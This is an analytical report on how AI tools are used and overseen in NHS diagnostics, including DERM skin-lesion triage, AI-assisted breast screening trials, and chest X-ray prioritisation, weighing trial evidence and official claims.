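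The complaint that oversight adds work is different from the complaint that it fails. On any one scan, a radiologist who reads the whole image and then considers the AI's flag does more work but provides a genuine check, while one who only glances at the flag saves time but provides a weak check. Both complaints can be true of the same department if staff check thoroughly on quiet days and hurry on busy ones.

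The newsletter gives no figures for the extra work. Most clinical directors surveyed by the Royal College of Radiologists had seen no change in workload from AI that helps interpret images, so any general increase is probably small. A small increase would be good news for the radiologists the sceptics describe, but it can't show whether they are checking carefully.

### The reply that oversight can be improved

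Defenders of the NHS position can accept much of this and still keep the clinician as overseer. If doctors check badly because they are rushed, untrained or unable to see how reliable an output is, the NHS can change those conditions. *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, from England's patient safety investigator, HSSIB, calls for "meaningful oversight" and welcomes proposed guidance for manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities in the European Union, describes oversight in more practical terms. Hospitals there must appoint qualified people to supervise high-risk systems, with the authority and technical means to switch them off.

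Lawton's team also partly supports this view. It wants clinicians to stay responsible, but to be given the training and information that would make that fair.

More time is the hardest of these remedies for the NHS to provide, because staff shortages are one of its reasons for buying AI. Training also has a limit, because a radiologist can know how rare cancers are among unflagged scans and still not know which scans to look at twice. In the invented example, there are 15 cancers among the 8,925 unflagged scans, or one in every 595.

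Hospitals could record how often clinicians overrule the software, but a low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A better test would compare what clinicians find with and without AI, under ordinary workloads, in cases where the correct answer later becomes known.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that radiologists working alone would find 80 of the 100 cancers in the example, including 12 of the 15 that the software misses. With the software, they find 83 of the 85 flagged cancers but only 8 of the 15 unflagged ones, because the absence of a flag reassures them. They would then be a weaker check on the software's misses, as the critics say, but they would find 91 cancers in total instead of 80. Patients as a whole would be better off, though a few would have an overlooked cancer that an unaided radiologist would have found.

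A trial could test whether better conditions would bring the 8 back up to 12, by giving some radiologists extra time or training, or by having them record an opinion before they see the flag. If one more minute on each unflagged scan were enough, that would support the defenders' case, though finding the four extra cancers would take about 149 hours of radiologists' time. If nothing raised the number, the hospital would need better software or a separate reader who never sees the flags, because telling the same radiologists to be careful would not protect those patients.

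## The case for letting AI settle some cases alone

Some people argue that because a clinician's check can be weak, the NHS should drop it for certain groups of patients that a hospital can define in advance, such as adults whose GP wants a mole checked for cancer. If software is at least as accurate as a specialist on such a group, having a specialist look at every case takes up scarce time and prevents few mistakes. The check may even make results worse, because the specialist will sometimes be wrong to overrule the software.

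This argument needs more than a good accuracy figure. The software has to be compared with the specialists these patients would otherwise have seen. The hospital has to keep out cases the software can't assess. And somebody has to find out what happened to the patients who went home, because no specialist looked at them.

The argument has advanced furthest in the NHS for skin cancer. Skin Analytics, a British company, sells DERM, software that hospitals can use without a dermatologist reviewing every patient, and NHS England supports that use. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* argues that autonomous use offers the greatest gains in productivity, but concedes that a lack of independently assessed data has held it back. One respondent to NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* wrote that the NHS could neither give each consultant more patients nor train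 new consultants fast enough, so the remaining option was to have AI remove the harmless cases first.

Opponents include many dermatologists and patients. In breast screening, where the proposals are more modest, a critic in the New Statesman (2025) argued that the productivity gains from replacing doctors were driving the whole effort.

### How DERM sorts skin lesions

UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million GP referrals a year, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer.

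After a GP refers the patient, they have a short imaging appointment. A healthcare assistant, nurse or photographer takes a close-up of the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, which magnifies the skin. DERM then gives the image one of seven labels. Three are for cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma), three are for conditions that may precede or resemble cancer, and the last is for benign lesions. If the lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the most serious label.

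If DERM labels a lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway and send the result with advice to watch the lesion and come back if it changes. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do. The dermatologist can correct false alarms this way, but nobody checks the benign results when DERM is used autonomously. Hospitals can add a "second read", in which a dermatologist also looks at the lesions that DERM has labelled benign.

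About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM, including those under hair, on the palms or soles, or around the nails. DERM also works from the image alone. The dermatologist who reviews a high-risk case has the patient's medical history as well, according to Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022).

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider a second read when they first introduce DERM and allows them to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how it is working locally. Patients must give informed consent first. In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced that NHS England's South East region was adopting autonomous DERM. The company's *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) calls this the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history.

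This is hard to reconcile with Ian Murray's promise that clinicians would make every diagnostic decision. The patient receives a letter saying that the mole appears harmless, and most people would call that a diagnosis, although a defender of the promise could say that DERM only takes people out of an urgent queue.

### NICE's permission and its conditions

NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM at all. The final guidance of May 2025 allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while they and the company collect better evidence. NICE will then decide whether the NHS should use it routinely.

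The permission covers adults on the urgent pathway, in services where dermatologists already assess photographs remotely (teledermatology). Skin Analytics must confirm to NICE every year that the evidence is being collected, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if it isn't. Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy regularly and add further safeguards where needed.

A healthcare professional must review the case of anyone with black or brown skin. There is little evidence about these patients. One of the main studies included no people with black skin, and in another they made up 1% of participants. Skin Analytics' own data show no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE's committee thought the numbers too small to rely on. These patients make up 2–4% of the total, according to the company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, and its system automatically sends them to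 a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them. The rule therefore places little burden on the service, but it also makes human review of the picture depend on the patient's skin colour.

### The cancers that DERM misses

Skin Analytics supplied NICE with data on 85,955 lesions from NHS services. DERM's sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common types. But only 27,747 of those lesions had been analysed by a recent version of the software and had a confirmed outcome that NICE's assessors could use.

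A study in ordinary clinics compared DERM directly with dermatologists who assessed photographs. DERM detected 63 of 67 cancers (94.0% sensitivity) and the dermatologists detected 65 (97.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. In another study, DERM had slightly higher sensitivity than dermatologists who saw patients in person (96.0% against 93.8%), but it correctly cleared far fewer of the harmless lesions (45.0% against 77.4%). Neither study tested whether DERM and the dermatologists were equivalent. NICE's committee concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, which is a weaker finding than evidence that it is as good.

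In the independent assessment behind NICE's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) estimated that autonomous DERM would discharge about half of the patients it assessed, and that around 1% of all patients would go home with a malignant lesion. Out of 10,000 patients, about 5,000 would be discharged, 100 of them with a cancer. Most of these cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. NICE's figures imply fewer missed cancers. If 6% of the 10,000 patients have cancer and DERM's sensitivity is 95%, it would miss 30 of the 600 cancers. The two estimates come from different groups of patients, and DERM will miss more cancers in a clinic where more patients have cancer.

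How much would a dermatologist's second read help? NICE's assessors estimated that it could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would find 18 of the 30 missed cancers. In two NHS trusts, though, the second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM had proposed. Putting these figures together gives a rough idea of what the check costs:

| Per 10,000 patients assessed | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
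|---|---|---|
| Benign results that a dermatologist reviews | 0 | 5,000 |
| Patients discharged | 5,000 | 2,500 to 3,000 |
| Cancers missed, out of 600 | 30 | 12 |

The dermatologists would keep 2,000 to 2,500 more people on the urgent pathway to find 18 extra cancers, or one cancer for every 110 to 140 people. The company charges £17 for each second read, so the reviews alone would cost £85,000, or about £4,700 for each extra cancer. This calculation treats each patient as having one lesion and combines results from different hospitals, so it shows only the rough scale of the trade-off.

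On these numbers, a human check does lower one kind of accuracy, because dermatologists find more of the cancers but wrongly keep many more healthy people under suspicion. Whether that makes the service worse depends on how the harm from missed cancers compares with the harm from a couple of thousand unnecessary reviews, which delay other people's care. Few people would hesitate to keep the check if the 18 cancers were all melanomas, but the case for it would be much weaker if nearly all were small basal cell carcinomas that a GP would catch a few months later.

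Supporters of autonomous use often quote a different measure, the share of all-clears that are correct. Medical Brief's *First AI skin cancer detector approved in Europe* (2025) reports 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists. When a disease is rare, even a poor test scores high on this measure. In the example, about 99.4% of the all-clears DERM gave alone would be correct, and if half as many patients had cancer, the figure would rise to 99.7% without any improvement in the software. The comparison with dermatologists is fair only if cancer was equally common in both groups of patients.

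Autonomous use also makes missed cancers harder to count. When a dermatologist reads every case, the hospital finds out about some of DERM's mistakes within days. Once the second read stops, the hospital finds out only if the patient returns or someone matches discharged patients with later cancer records. *Deploying AI for skin cancer in NHS*, an account of one service's move to autonomous use, reports a sensitivity of 97.3% and 10,737 cases assessed. That result is encouraging, but the accuracy of a sensitivity figure from such a service depends on how thoroughly it follows up the patients it discharges.

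### What dermatologists object to

Walton and colleagues found opinion generally favourable to DERM as part of the pathway, but "very substantial resistance", particularly among clinicians, to using it without a dermatologist assessing the lesion. NICE's own evidence showed milder resistance. In interviews at four trusts that used DERM, 18 healthcare professionals said the second read reassured them, but they could accept its removal if enough data eventually supported that. People who work with a product may trust it because they have seen it perform well, or because the sceptics chose not to adopt it.

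The British Association of Dermatologists, the specialty's professional body, is not opposed in principle to AI settling some cases alone. In *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), Rubeta Matin, who leads the association's work on AI, said it was keen to see whether the software could safely reduce the number of patients dermatologists see unnecessarily. The association wants clearer regulation, more diverse data and better training first.

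One objection is that a dermatologist who sees the patient in person can examine more than the photographed lesion, and may find a cancer that neither the patient nor the GP had noticed. NICE's clinical experts raised this point, but they also said that dermatologists currently have too little time for full-body examinations, which largely answers it.

They had a stronger argument about patients with conditions other than cancer. DERM recognises only certain kinds of harmless lesion and does not treat anyone. A dermatologist might diagnose a painful inflammatory condition and prescribe treatment at the first appointment. DERM could move the same patient to the routine queue, so the urgent service would look more efficient while the patient waited longer. NICE therefore wants hospitals to measure the effect on both queues. Skin Analytics has publicised an evaluation by Chelsea and Westminster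 Hospital, claiming that DERM frees up 62% more dermatologist capacity, but this resolves the concern only if the routine clinics benefited too.

The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried that people would not believe an all-clear from software alone. Patients who go back to their GP for a second opinion use up some of the time that DERM saved. There is also little evidence about how much harm the missed cancers do. NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership covering Kent, Surrey and Sussex, found that DERM performed accurately and safely, but it had limited data on this harm.

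### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening differs because the NHS already has two people check every case. The NHS invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. It carries out around 2.1 million screenings a year, and fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer.

Two specialists read each mammogram, which is called double reading. If both think it looks normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If they disagree about whether to recall her for more tests, a third specialist or a panel decides, which is called arbitration. The second reader is there because a tired or unlucky first reader will miss some cancers, but for most women the second reading only confirms that nothing is wrong.

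AI can be used at several points in breast screening. It can replace the second reader, with people arbitrating when the software and the remaining specialist disagree. It can also assess mammograms first and sort them into those that need two specialists and those that need one. Researchers have also tried it as the arbitrator. In the first two arrangements a human still looks at every mammogram, so neither is autonomous in DERM's sense. But each removes a human reader who might have seen what the remaining one missed.

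### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers split nearly 106,000 women into two groups of similar size. In the first group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the second, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring mammograms.

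In a breast screening trial, radiologists working with AI found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), and those working without it found 262 (5.0 per 1,000). The AI group had a 29% higher detection rate and needed about 44% fewer readings. Gerald Lip, a Scottish breast radiologist, cites the trial in *The future of AI in breast screening*, published by Ireland's health service, the HSE, and says Sweden is about to switch to one human reader plus AI.

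Finding more cancers does not necessarily make screening better, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding those only adds treatment. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. If it is safe to reduce the number of human readings, interval cancers should not increase as a result.

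Eastern Eye's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* mentions the final results of MASAI, which The Lancet published in January 2026. Over two years, the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The trial met its aim of showing that AI was not materially worse. The gap of 11 cancers could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that AI was better.

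The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some of those women will have benefited from earlier treatment and others may have had treatment they never needed, but two years of follow-up is not enough to tell the two groups apart.

Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, matter most to the argument about removing readers. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists did little more than half the usual reading, and no more women went on to have an interval cancer. However, Sweden screens women more often than the NHS does, so a missed cancer in Britain has longer to grow before the next mammogram.

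### British studies of AI in breast screening

NHS Grampian, the health board for Aberdeen and the surrounding area, tested AI alongside its usual readers on mammograms from more than 10,000 women. Times Higher Education reported the result in *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. Since fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, a 10% increase in detection in a study of that size means finding about ten more cancers. The researchers suggest that AI could take over one of the two readings when a mammogram looks normal.

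Larger NHS studies have tested AI on old mammograms. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) covered 50,000 women from two NHS centres, with long follow-up to show who later developed cancer. The researchers replaced the second reader's opinion with the software's, and 22 readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. After arbitration, AI plus one human was no worse than two humans on sensitivity or specificity, within a margin of 5%.

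Including arbitration was important because about one case in six needed it. Each of those cases takes up at least one more specialist's time, so replacing a reader saves less than half of the work. Including it also tests whether arbitrators accept the cancers that the AI correctly finds, since a woman doesn't benefit from the AI's finding if they overrule it.

*AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* describes a broader, three-part NHS evaluation of Google's software covering 175,000 women. One part used mammograms from 125,000 women at five screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The 50,000 women in the arbitration study may well be among the rest, so the two results should not count as separate confirmation.

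Researchers can use old mammograms to study interval cancers without waiting years for them to appear. But only a trial in working clinics can show how a radiologist behaves when she knows that no colleague will read the mammogram after her. She might take more care, or she might rely on the software.

### The EDITH trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is that trial. The University of Warwick, the University of Cambridge and Cambridge University Hospitals lead it, with £10 million of government money. It should include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025).

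Each centre uses one AI product, which the researchers assign at random, and runs three arrangements on different clinic days:

| Arm | First step | Human readers | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A specialist reads | Two | If the readers disagree |
| AI as second reader | A specialist reads, then AI looks for missed cancers | One | If the specialist and the AI disagree |
| AI sorts first | AI rates the likelihood of cancer and the readers see its rating | One if low, two if high | If there is disagreement, and always if the AI's score is very high |

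In the second arm, the specialist reads the mammogram without help and the software checks the specialist's reading, which reverses the usual form of oversight. If the AI flags something the specialist did not, people decide whether to recall the woman. If neither finds anything, she gets an all-clear after one person has read her mammogram. The third arm is closer to MASAI. Its single reader knows that the software has rated the mammogram low-risk, which may make a faint cancer easier to dismiss.

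Women are in the trial unless they opt out, whereas DERM patients must first agree. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that each centre begins with a short period in which two specialists read as usual and can also see the AI's result. It also says that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. In practice, this protects women from being recalled by the software alone, but those given a normal result by one specialist and the AI won't have had a second human opinion.

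The trial started later than expected. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in February 2025 that testing was expected to start that April with five AI products. The first women joined at Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, and the trial now has four products. The other sites will open over the coming months. In NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, national cancer director Peter Johnson promised that a specialist would still see every scan. The announcement also says success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists.

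The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but still called for more doctors. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Harden said that the research could show how AI can safely increase capacity, and noted that more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. His predecessor, Katharine Halliday, had called expert clinical oversight "essential" in the College's *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH*. The charity Prevent Breast Cancer also said in its response, *AI breast screening trial*, that the NHS must keep training specialists.

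EDITH should provide good evidence on cancers found and women recalled. Each arm will have roughly 220,000 women. The researchers will look for at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, or about 220 per arm, and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000, or about 440.

One specialist with AI might instead find exactly as many cancers as two specialists do. That might be the most useful result for the NHS, because it would need one fewer specialist to read each scan without harming patients. EDITH's main test would record this as a failure to show an improvement, which wouldn't prove that detection was just as good. The trial should be large enough for the researchers to estimate any loss in detection fairly closely, but whoever decides on national use will have to judge how large a possible loss to accept.

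The first results will also come before the researchers finish counting interval cancers, which they plan to do over three years. If the last women join in late 2029, as NHS England's timetable suggests, the full results will arrive no earlier than late 2032, and the products will have changed by then. Because a person reads every mammogram in all three arms, EDITH cannot directly show what would happen if nobody read them. Towards the end, the researchers will run the competing products on stored mammograms from the trial. This should give an estimate of how AI would perform alone, but it will not affect the women's care.

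### Reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Radiology's closest equivalent to DERM would be software that issues the report when a chest X-ray is normal. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification for such a product in 2022. The software clears only the X-rays it rates as very unlikely to show any abnormality, and radiologists read the rest.

A hospital would set the software to be more cautious than in the invented example, where 15 cancers were among the 8,925 unflagged scans. At a far more cautious setting, it could clear perhaps 3,000 of the 10,000 scans and miss one or two cancers. Radiologists would then have 30% fewer scans to read, but the time saved would be less than 30% because normal scans are usually the quickest to read.

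"Normal" is also a broader claim than "no cancer". A chest X-ray can show an infection, a broken rib, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, and the software would have to recognise everything a radiologist ought to report. DERM's task is easier, because a GP has already picked out the lesion and asked one question about it.

UK law is a further obstacle. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require hospitals to ensure that every X-ray exposure has a recorded clinical evaluation. They assign the tasks involved to people the hospital has authorised, and the usual interpretation is that software cannot be one of them. The rule also covers mammograms and CT scans but not photographs of moles, which may be partly why autonomous AI reached dermatology before radiology. Parliament could change the regulations, but ministers have promised the opposite for chest X-rays.

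### What "support" can mean

The arrangements differ in how many people look at the image before a patient gets an all-clear:

| Arrangement | People who look first |
|---|---|
| Standard breast screening | Two |
| Breast screening with AI as second reader | One |
| Breast screening with AI sorting first, low-risk result | One |
| Chest X-ray with AI flags | One |
| DERM with a second read | One |
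| DERM used autonomously | None |
| AI reporting of normal chest X-rays, as proposed | None |

"Support" for clinicians covers two different things. On chest X-rays, AI flags supplement a human reading. In breast screening, AI takes over one of the two readings that specialists do today. A minister can therefore promise that a human will look at every breast screening case while planning to halve the number of human readings.

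## Whether AI flags on chest X-rays lead to earlier diagnosis

An AI flag on a chest X-ray could lead to earlier diagnosis of lung cancer by moving the X-ray up the queue or by drawing the reader's attention to a cancer that might otherwise go unnoticed for months. Ministers claim both benefits. NHS researchers have tested the first in a large randomised trial, but there is much less evidence about the second.

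### From the image to the flag

Developers train a chest X-ray model on a large collection of past images, each labelled with the abnormalities it shows. A training program repeatedly compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the model to reduce its errors. The model learns to respond to patterns of light and dark that tended to accompany a label such as "nodule", a small round spot that may be an early cancer, so nobody has to write a rule describing what a tumour looks like.

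When a radiographer saves a new X-ray, the hospital's system sends a copy to the AI software. One widely studied product is qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that qXR runs on remote servers and looks for 29 kinds of abnormality. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of qXR in Scotland, reports that it can assess an image within 30 seconds of the X-ray.

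Models of this kind give each possible finding a score and raise a flag if the score passes a threshold. Suppose an X-ray scores 0.72 for a nodule, 0.31 for an enlarged heart and 0.04 for fluid around the lung. With a threshold of 0.5 for each, the software would flag only the nodule. It then returns a copy of the image with the finding labelled and its location marked, usually by a box or a coloured heat map. The mark shows which area led to the flag but doesn't explain why the model classed it as abnormal.

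The choice of threshold for flagging an X-ray depends on more than accuracy. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals in the national programme expected to adjust their thresholds in the early months to control demand for further scans. The same X-ray could therefore be flagged in a hospital with spare CT scanners but not in one without them.

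Hospitals must also decide which findings should move an X-ray to the front of the queue. If every enlarged heart is prioritised, the front will soon fill with patients who don't have cancer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that earlier schemes mostly relied on experts' judgement to choose these findings. It gives a lung cancer rate of 1.4% for chest X-rays requested by GPs, and the rate in the main English trial was 0.6%, so even a good tool will raise many false alarms.

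Networks in the national programme trained readers to form their own opinion before looking at the software's output. Prioritisation makes that harder, because a reader who finds a routine X-ray at the top of the list can guess that the software flagged it.

### The AI Diagnostic Fund

NHS England announced the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund in June 2023. The money went to imaging networks, which were to buy software for chest X-rays or chest CT scans for their trusts. The national evaluators count 66 trusts, while NHS England's page on the fund gives 64.

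NICE was more cautious, advising in 2023 that hospitals already using such software on GPs' patients could continue only as part of an evaluation and alongside a clinician's review, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays*. It wanted the money to come from companies, research budgets or other sources outside core NHS funding. NHS England was paying for a rollout across half the country's trusts while NICE was still asking for research.

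The rollout was also much slower than planned. NHS England expected networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools a month later. The first trusts went live in April 2024, and by November 2024 only 24 of the 66 had done so.

Ramsay and colleagues, an evaluation team from University College London, Cambridge and the Nuffield Trust, spent ten months finding out why. They held 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and training sessions, and analysed 166 documents from ten networks and six trusts. They recruited sites partly through expressions of interest, so they may have heard less from the trusts that were struggling most.

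Buying the software took longer than planned. Each network assembled a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and managers to score the bids. Quality counted for 40% to 80% of the marks and price for 20% to 50%. Some losing companies disputed the decisions. Nine of the ten networks had chosen a product by the end of the study, and all nine had picked one of the same two suppliers. The three networks the team studied most closely signed their contracts in March, May and September 2024.

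Once a contract was in place, each trust still needed local approval for clinical safety and data protection, a log of possible hazards and a written procedure for using the software. Technicians had to connect the software to the trust's image archive and to the separate system that holds radiology reports, then test that images and results arrived correctly. This was easier in one network because all its trusts used the same archive. Elsewhere, staff had to work out the connections again at each hospital. Some trusts also ran the software in "shadow mode" for a while, without using its output in clinical decisions.

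Much of this work fell to people who already had a full-time job. Trusts with a project manager described that person as invaluable, and in trusts without one, clinicians learned to run an IT project alongside their clinical work. Nuffield Trust's *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2024), an early summary of the same study, suggested that the NHS consider buying such tools nationally and simplifying the approvals. Both would avoid some duplicated effort, but staff would still have to connect the software to 66 sets of local systems.

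Networks also had different reasons for buying the software. Of the ten, eight wanted prioritisation, nine wanted help in spotting possible lung cancer, and five wanted to detect misplaced feeding or breathing tubes. These differences make it hard to say whether the programme as a whole worked, because a tool that catches misplaced tubes could succeed without affecting any cancer diagnoses. Two networks had no plans to tell patients about the AI.

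### What the evaluators found once the tools were running

Because of the delays, the team could say little about the tools in use after its first phase. *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) sets out plans for detailed studies of three trusts and lighter ones of up to nine more. Three of the researchers described the results in a Nuffield Trust interview, *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), and said they were writing several papers.

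Where this could be measured, the software had prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer. Hospitals were more likely to report images of suspected cancer within 24 hours than less urgent images. Prioritisation should produce this gap, but some of it would exist without AI, because the two groups of patients differ and hospitals already try to read the most worrying X-rays first.

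The number of people sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and the researchers could not tell why. Outcomes were better in trusts without major CT capacity problems. Staff generally liked the tools and found them reassuring.

The team's economic analysis found lower costs and better health outcomes than in the period just before the software arrived. But Kevin Herbert, the team's economist, called the health gain "negligible", and trusts did not fully report their set-up costs. Anything else that changed when the software was introduced could also have affected the comparison.

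Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the three researchers interviewed, was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools. NHS England had apparently not considered this when it chose whom to fund. One trust had to stop using its product because the supplier went bankrupt.

### The claim that eight days became four

The government called the software "proven technology" in June 2026, when it announced the £20 million extension to every trust. As its main evidence, the Department of Health and Social Care cited speed, stating that radiologists using the tools analyse scans in an average of four days, "compared to eight days for the most complex cases previously".

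Taken literally, the sentence compares the four days that scans in general now take with the eight days that the most complex ones used to take. If a quarter of a hospital's scans used to take eight days and the rest took two, its old average was three and a half days, so a new average of four would mean it had become slower. The department may have meant that complex scans now take four days, but it didn't write that. In the same announcement, Ian Murray said that a worried patient gets an answer "in four days instead of eight", without mentioning that the eight days applied only to the most complex scans.

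Eight days is also much longer than the typical wait for the patients ministers usually describe. Half of the chest X-rays requested by GPs in England in April 2025 had a report within two days, according to the national figures that Woznitza and colleagues cite. Both figures could be right, because a few very long waits can pull an average well above the median and the fund covers other patients too, but they suggest that the eight-day baseline describes an unusual group.

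The claim is based only on "early data", with no dates or comparison group given. An earlier press account attributed it to 25 trusts. The most likely source is the "benefits metrics" that every funded trust had to send NHS England, first for the period before AI and then after 3, 6 and 12 months. Networks upload these to FutureNHS, a platform for registered users who work in or with the health service, so they are hard for outsiders to check. When the evaluators examined the baseline metrics, only 8 of 11 networks had submitted data, and staff had found the data hard to collect.

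Better data would not by itself show whether AI caused an improvement. Some hospitals standardised their reporting codes, installed other software or reorganised who reads which scans at about the time they prepared for AI. The evaluators found that some of these changes were already reducing backlogs and turnaround times before the hospitals started using the AI, so a before-and-after comparison would wrongly count those gains as effects of the AI.

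The department also claims that more than 4 million people have received a faster diagnosis or all-clear for lung cancer. Prioritisation can't easily achieve this for everyone, because moving one X-ray forward pushes another back if the number of readers stays the same. The figure would make more sense as the number of patients whose X-rays the software has analysed.

### The LungIMPACT trial

LungIMPACT avoided the before-and-after problem by randomly assigning each weekday at five NHS trusts in England to be a prioritisation day or an ordinary day. On both kinds of day, the software analysed every chest X-ray requested by a GP, and the reader could see its marks. The only planned difference was that on prioritisation days the software also sent an alert to the worklist when it detected a possible abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray at once.

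The LungIMPACT trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024 and covered 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients. Leicester's hospitals supplied more than half of the X-rays. NHS England and a cancer charity funded the trial, and an independent statistician analysed the results without involvement from the investigators or Qure.ai. NICE had identified it as the only study under way that might answer the important clinical questions.

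The researchers followed patients until June 2025. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between days with and without prioritisation, and a ratio below 1 means that waits were shorter with it. The ratios are based on a kind of average that is less sensitive to a few very long waits, so they don't exactly match the medians beside them.

| Time from X-ray to | Prioritisation days (median) | Ordinary days (median) | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
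|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

Prioritisation shortened the wait for a report by 13 hours but did not measurably speed up any later step. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ either.

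The wait for a CT appears longer than the wait for a diagnosis because the researchers counted every later CT, including scans for unrelated problems months afterwards. They did this in case a clear result from the software had falsely reassured somebody and caused a delay. The unrelated scans could hide a real effect. The 2,766 scans within 14 days are a better test, since the original X-ray probably led to most of them. The interval for that group excludes a speed-up of more than about 9%, which is less than a day.

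The paper calls its results conclusive for both CT and diagnosis, which is too strong for diagnosis. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients, and the uncertainty interval runs from diagnosis 17% earlier to 16% later. On a typical wait of 46 days, that is about a week either way. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-day cut from 63 days, so they could have missed a gain of a few days, although the CT results make a large gain unlikely.

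However, slightly more patients had a CT within 14 days after an X-ray on a prioritisation day (1,452, or 3.4%, against 1,314, or 3.0%). The number of quick scans was not one of the trial's planned outcomes, and the extra scans did not lead to more urgent referrals or cancer diagnoses. The difference might be due to chance, or the extra scans might have been prompt checks on patients who turned out to be well. Still, an analysis of how long patients waited for a CT would miss an effect on how many had one quickly.

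The study's design may account for part of the 13-hour gain. X-rays from days with and without prioritisation presumably joined the same queue, so a flagged image from Tuesday could overtake an unflagged one left over from Monday. That would speed up the prioritisation group and slow down the other, making the gap between them larger than the benefit of using alerts every day.

Carey's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported encouraging interim results when the trial had reached nearly 72,000 X-rays. The final results did not support the claim in its title. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should leave out prioritisation when they install this kind of software for GPs' patients. The government announced its expansion less than three months later.

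### Why a faster report made so little difference

Even if all 13 hours saved on the report had carried through to the diagnosis, they would have shortened a 46-day wait by about 1%, which few patients would have noticed.

Reporting an X-ray hours earlier often doesn't bring the diagnosis forward at all. Nick Woznitza, the consultant radiographer who led the trial, told his London hospital trust, UCLH (2026), "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". If a reader reports a suspicious X-ray at 6pm on Monday instead of 7am on Tuesday, the clerk who books CT scans still starts work at 9am on Tuesday, and the next free slot is the same. The national median wait for a chest CT was 15 days in April 2025. The scan is followed by a clinic appointment, usually a biopsy, and a meeting of specialists.

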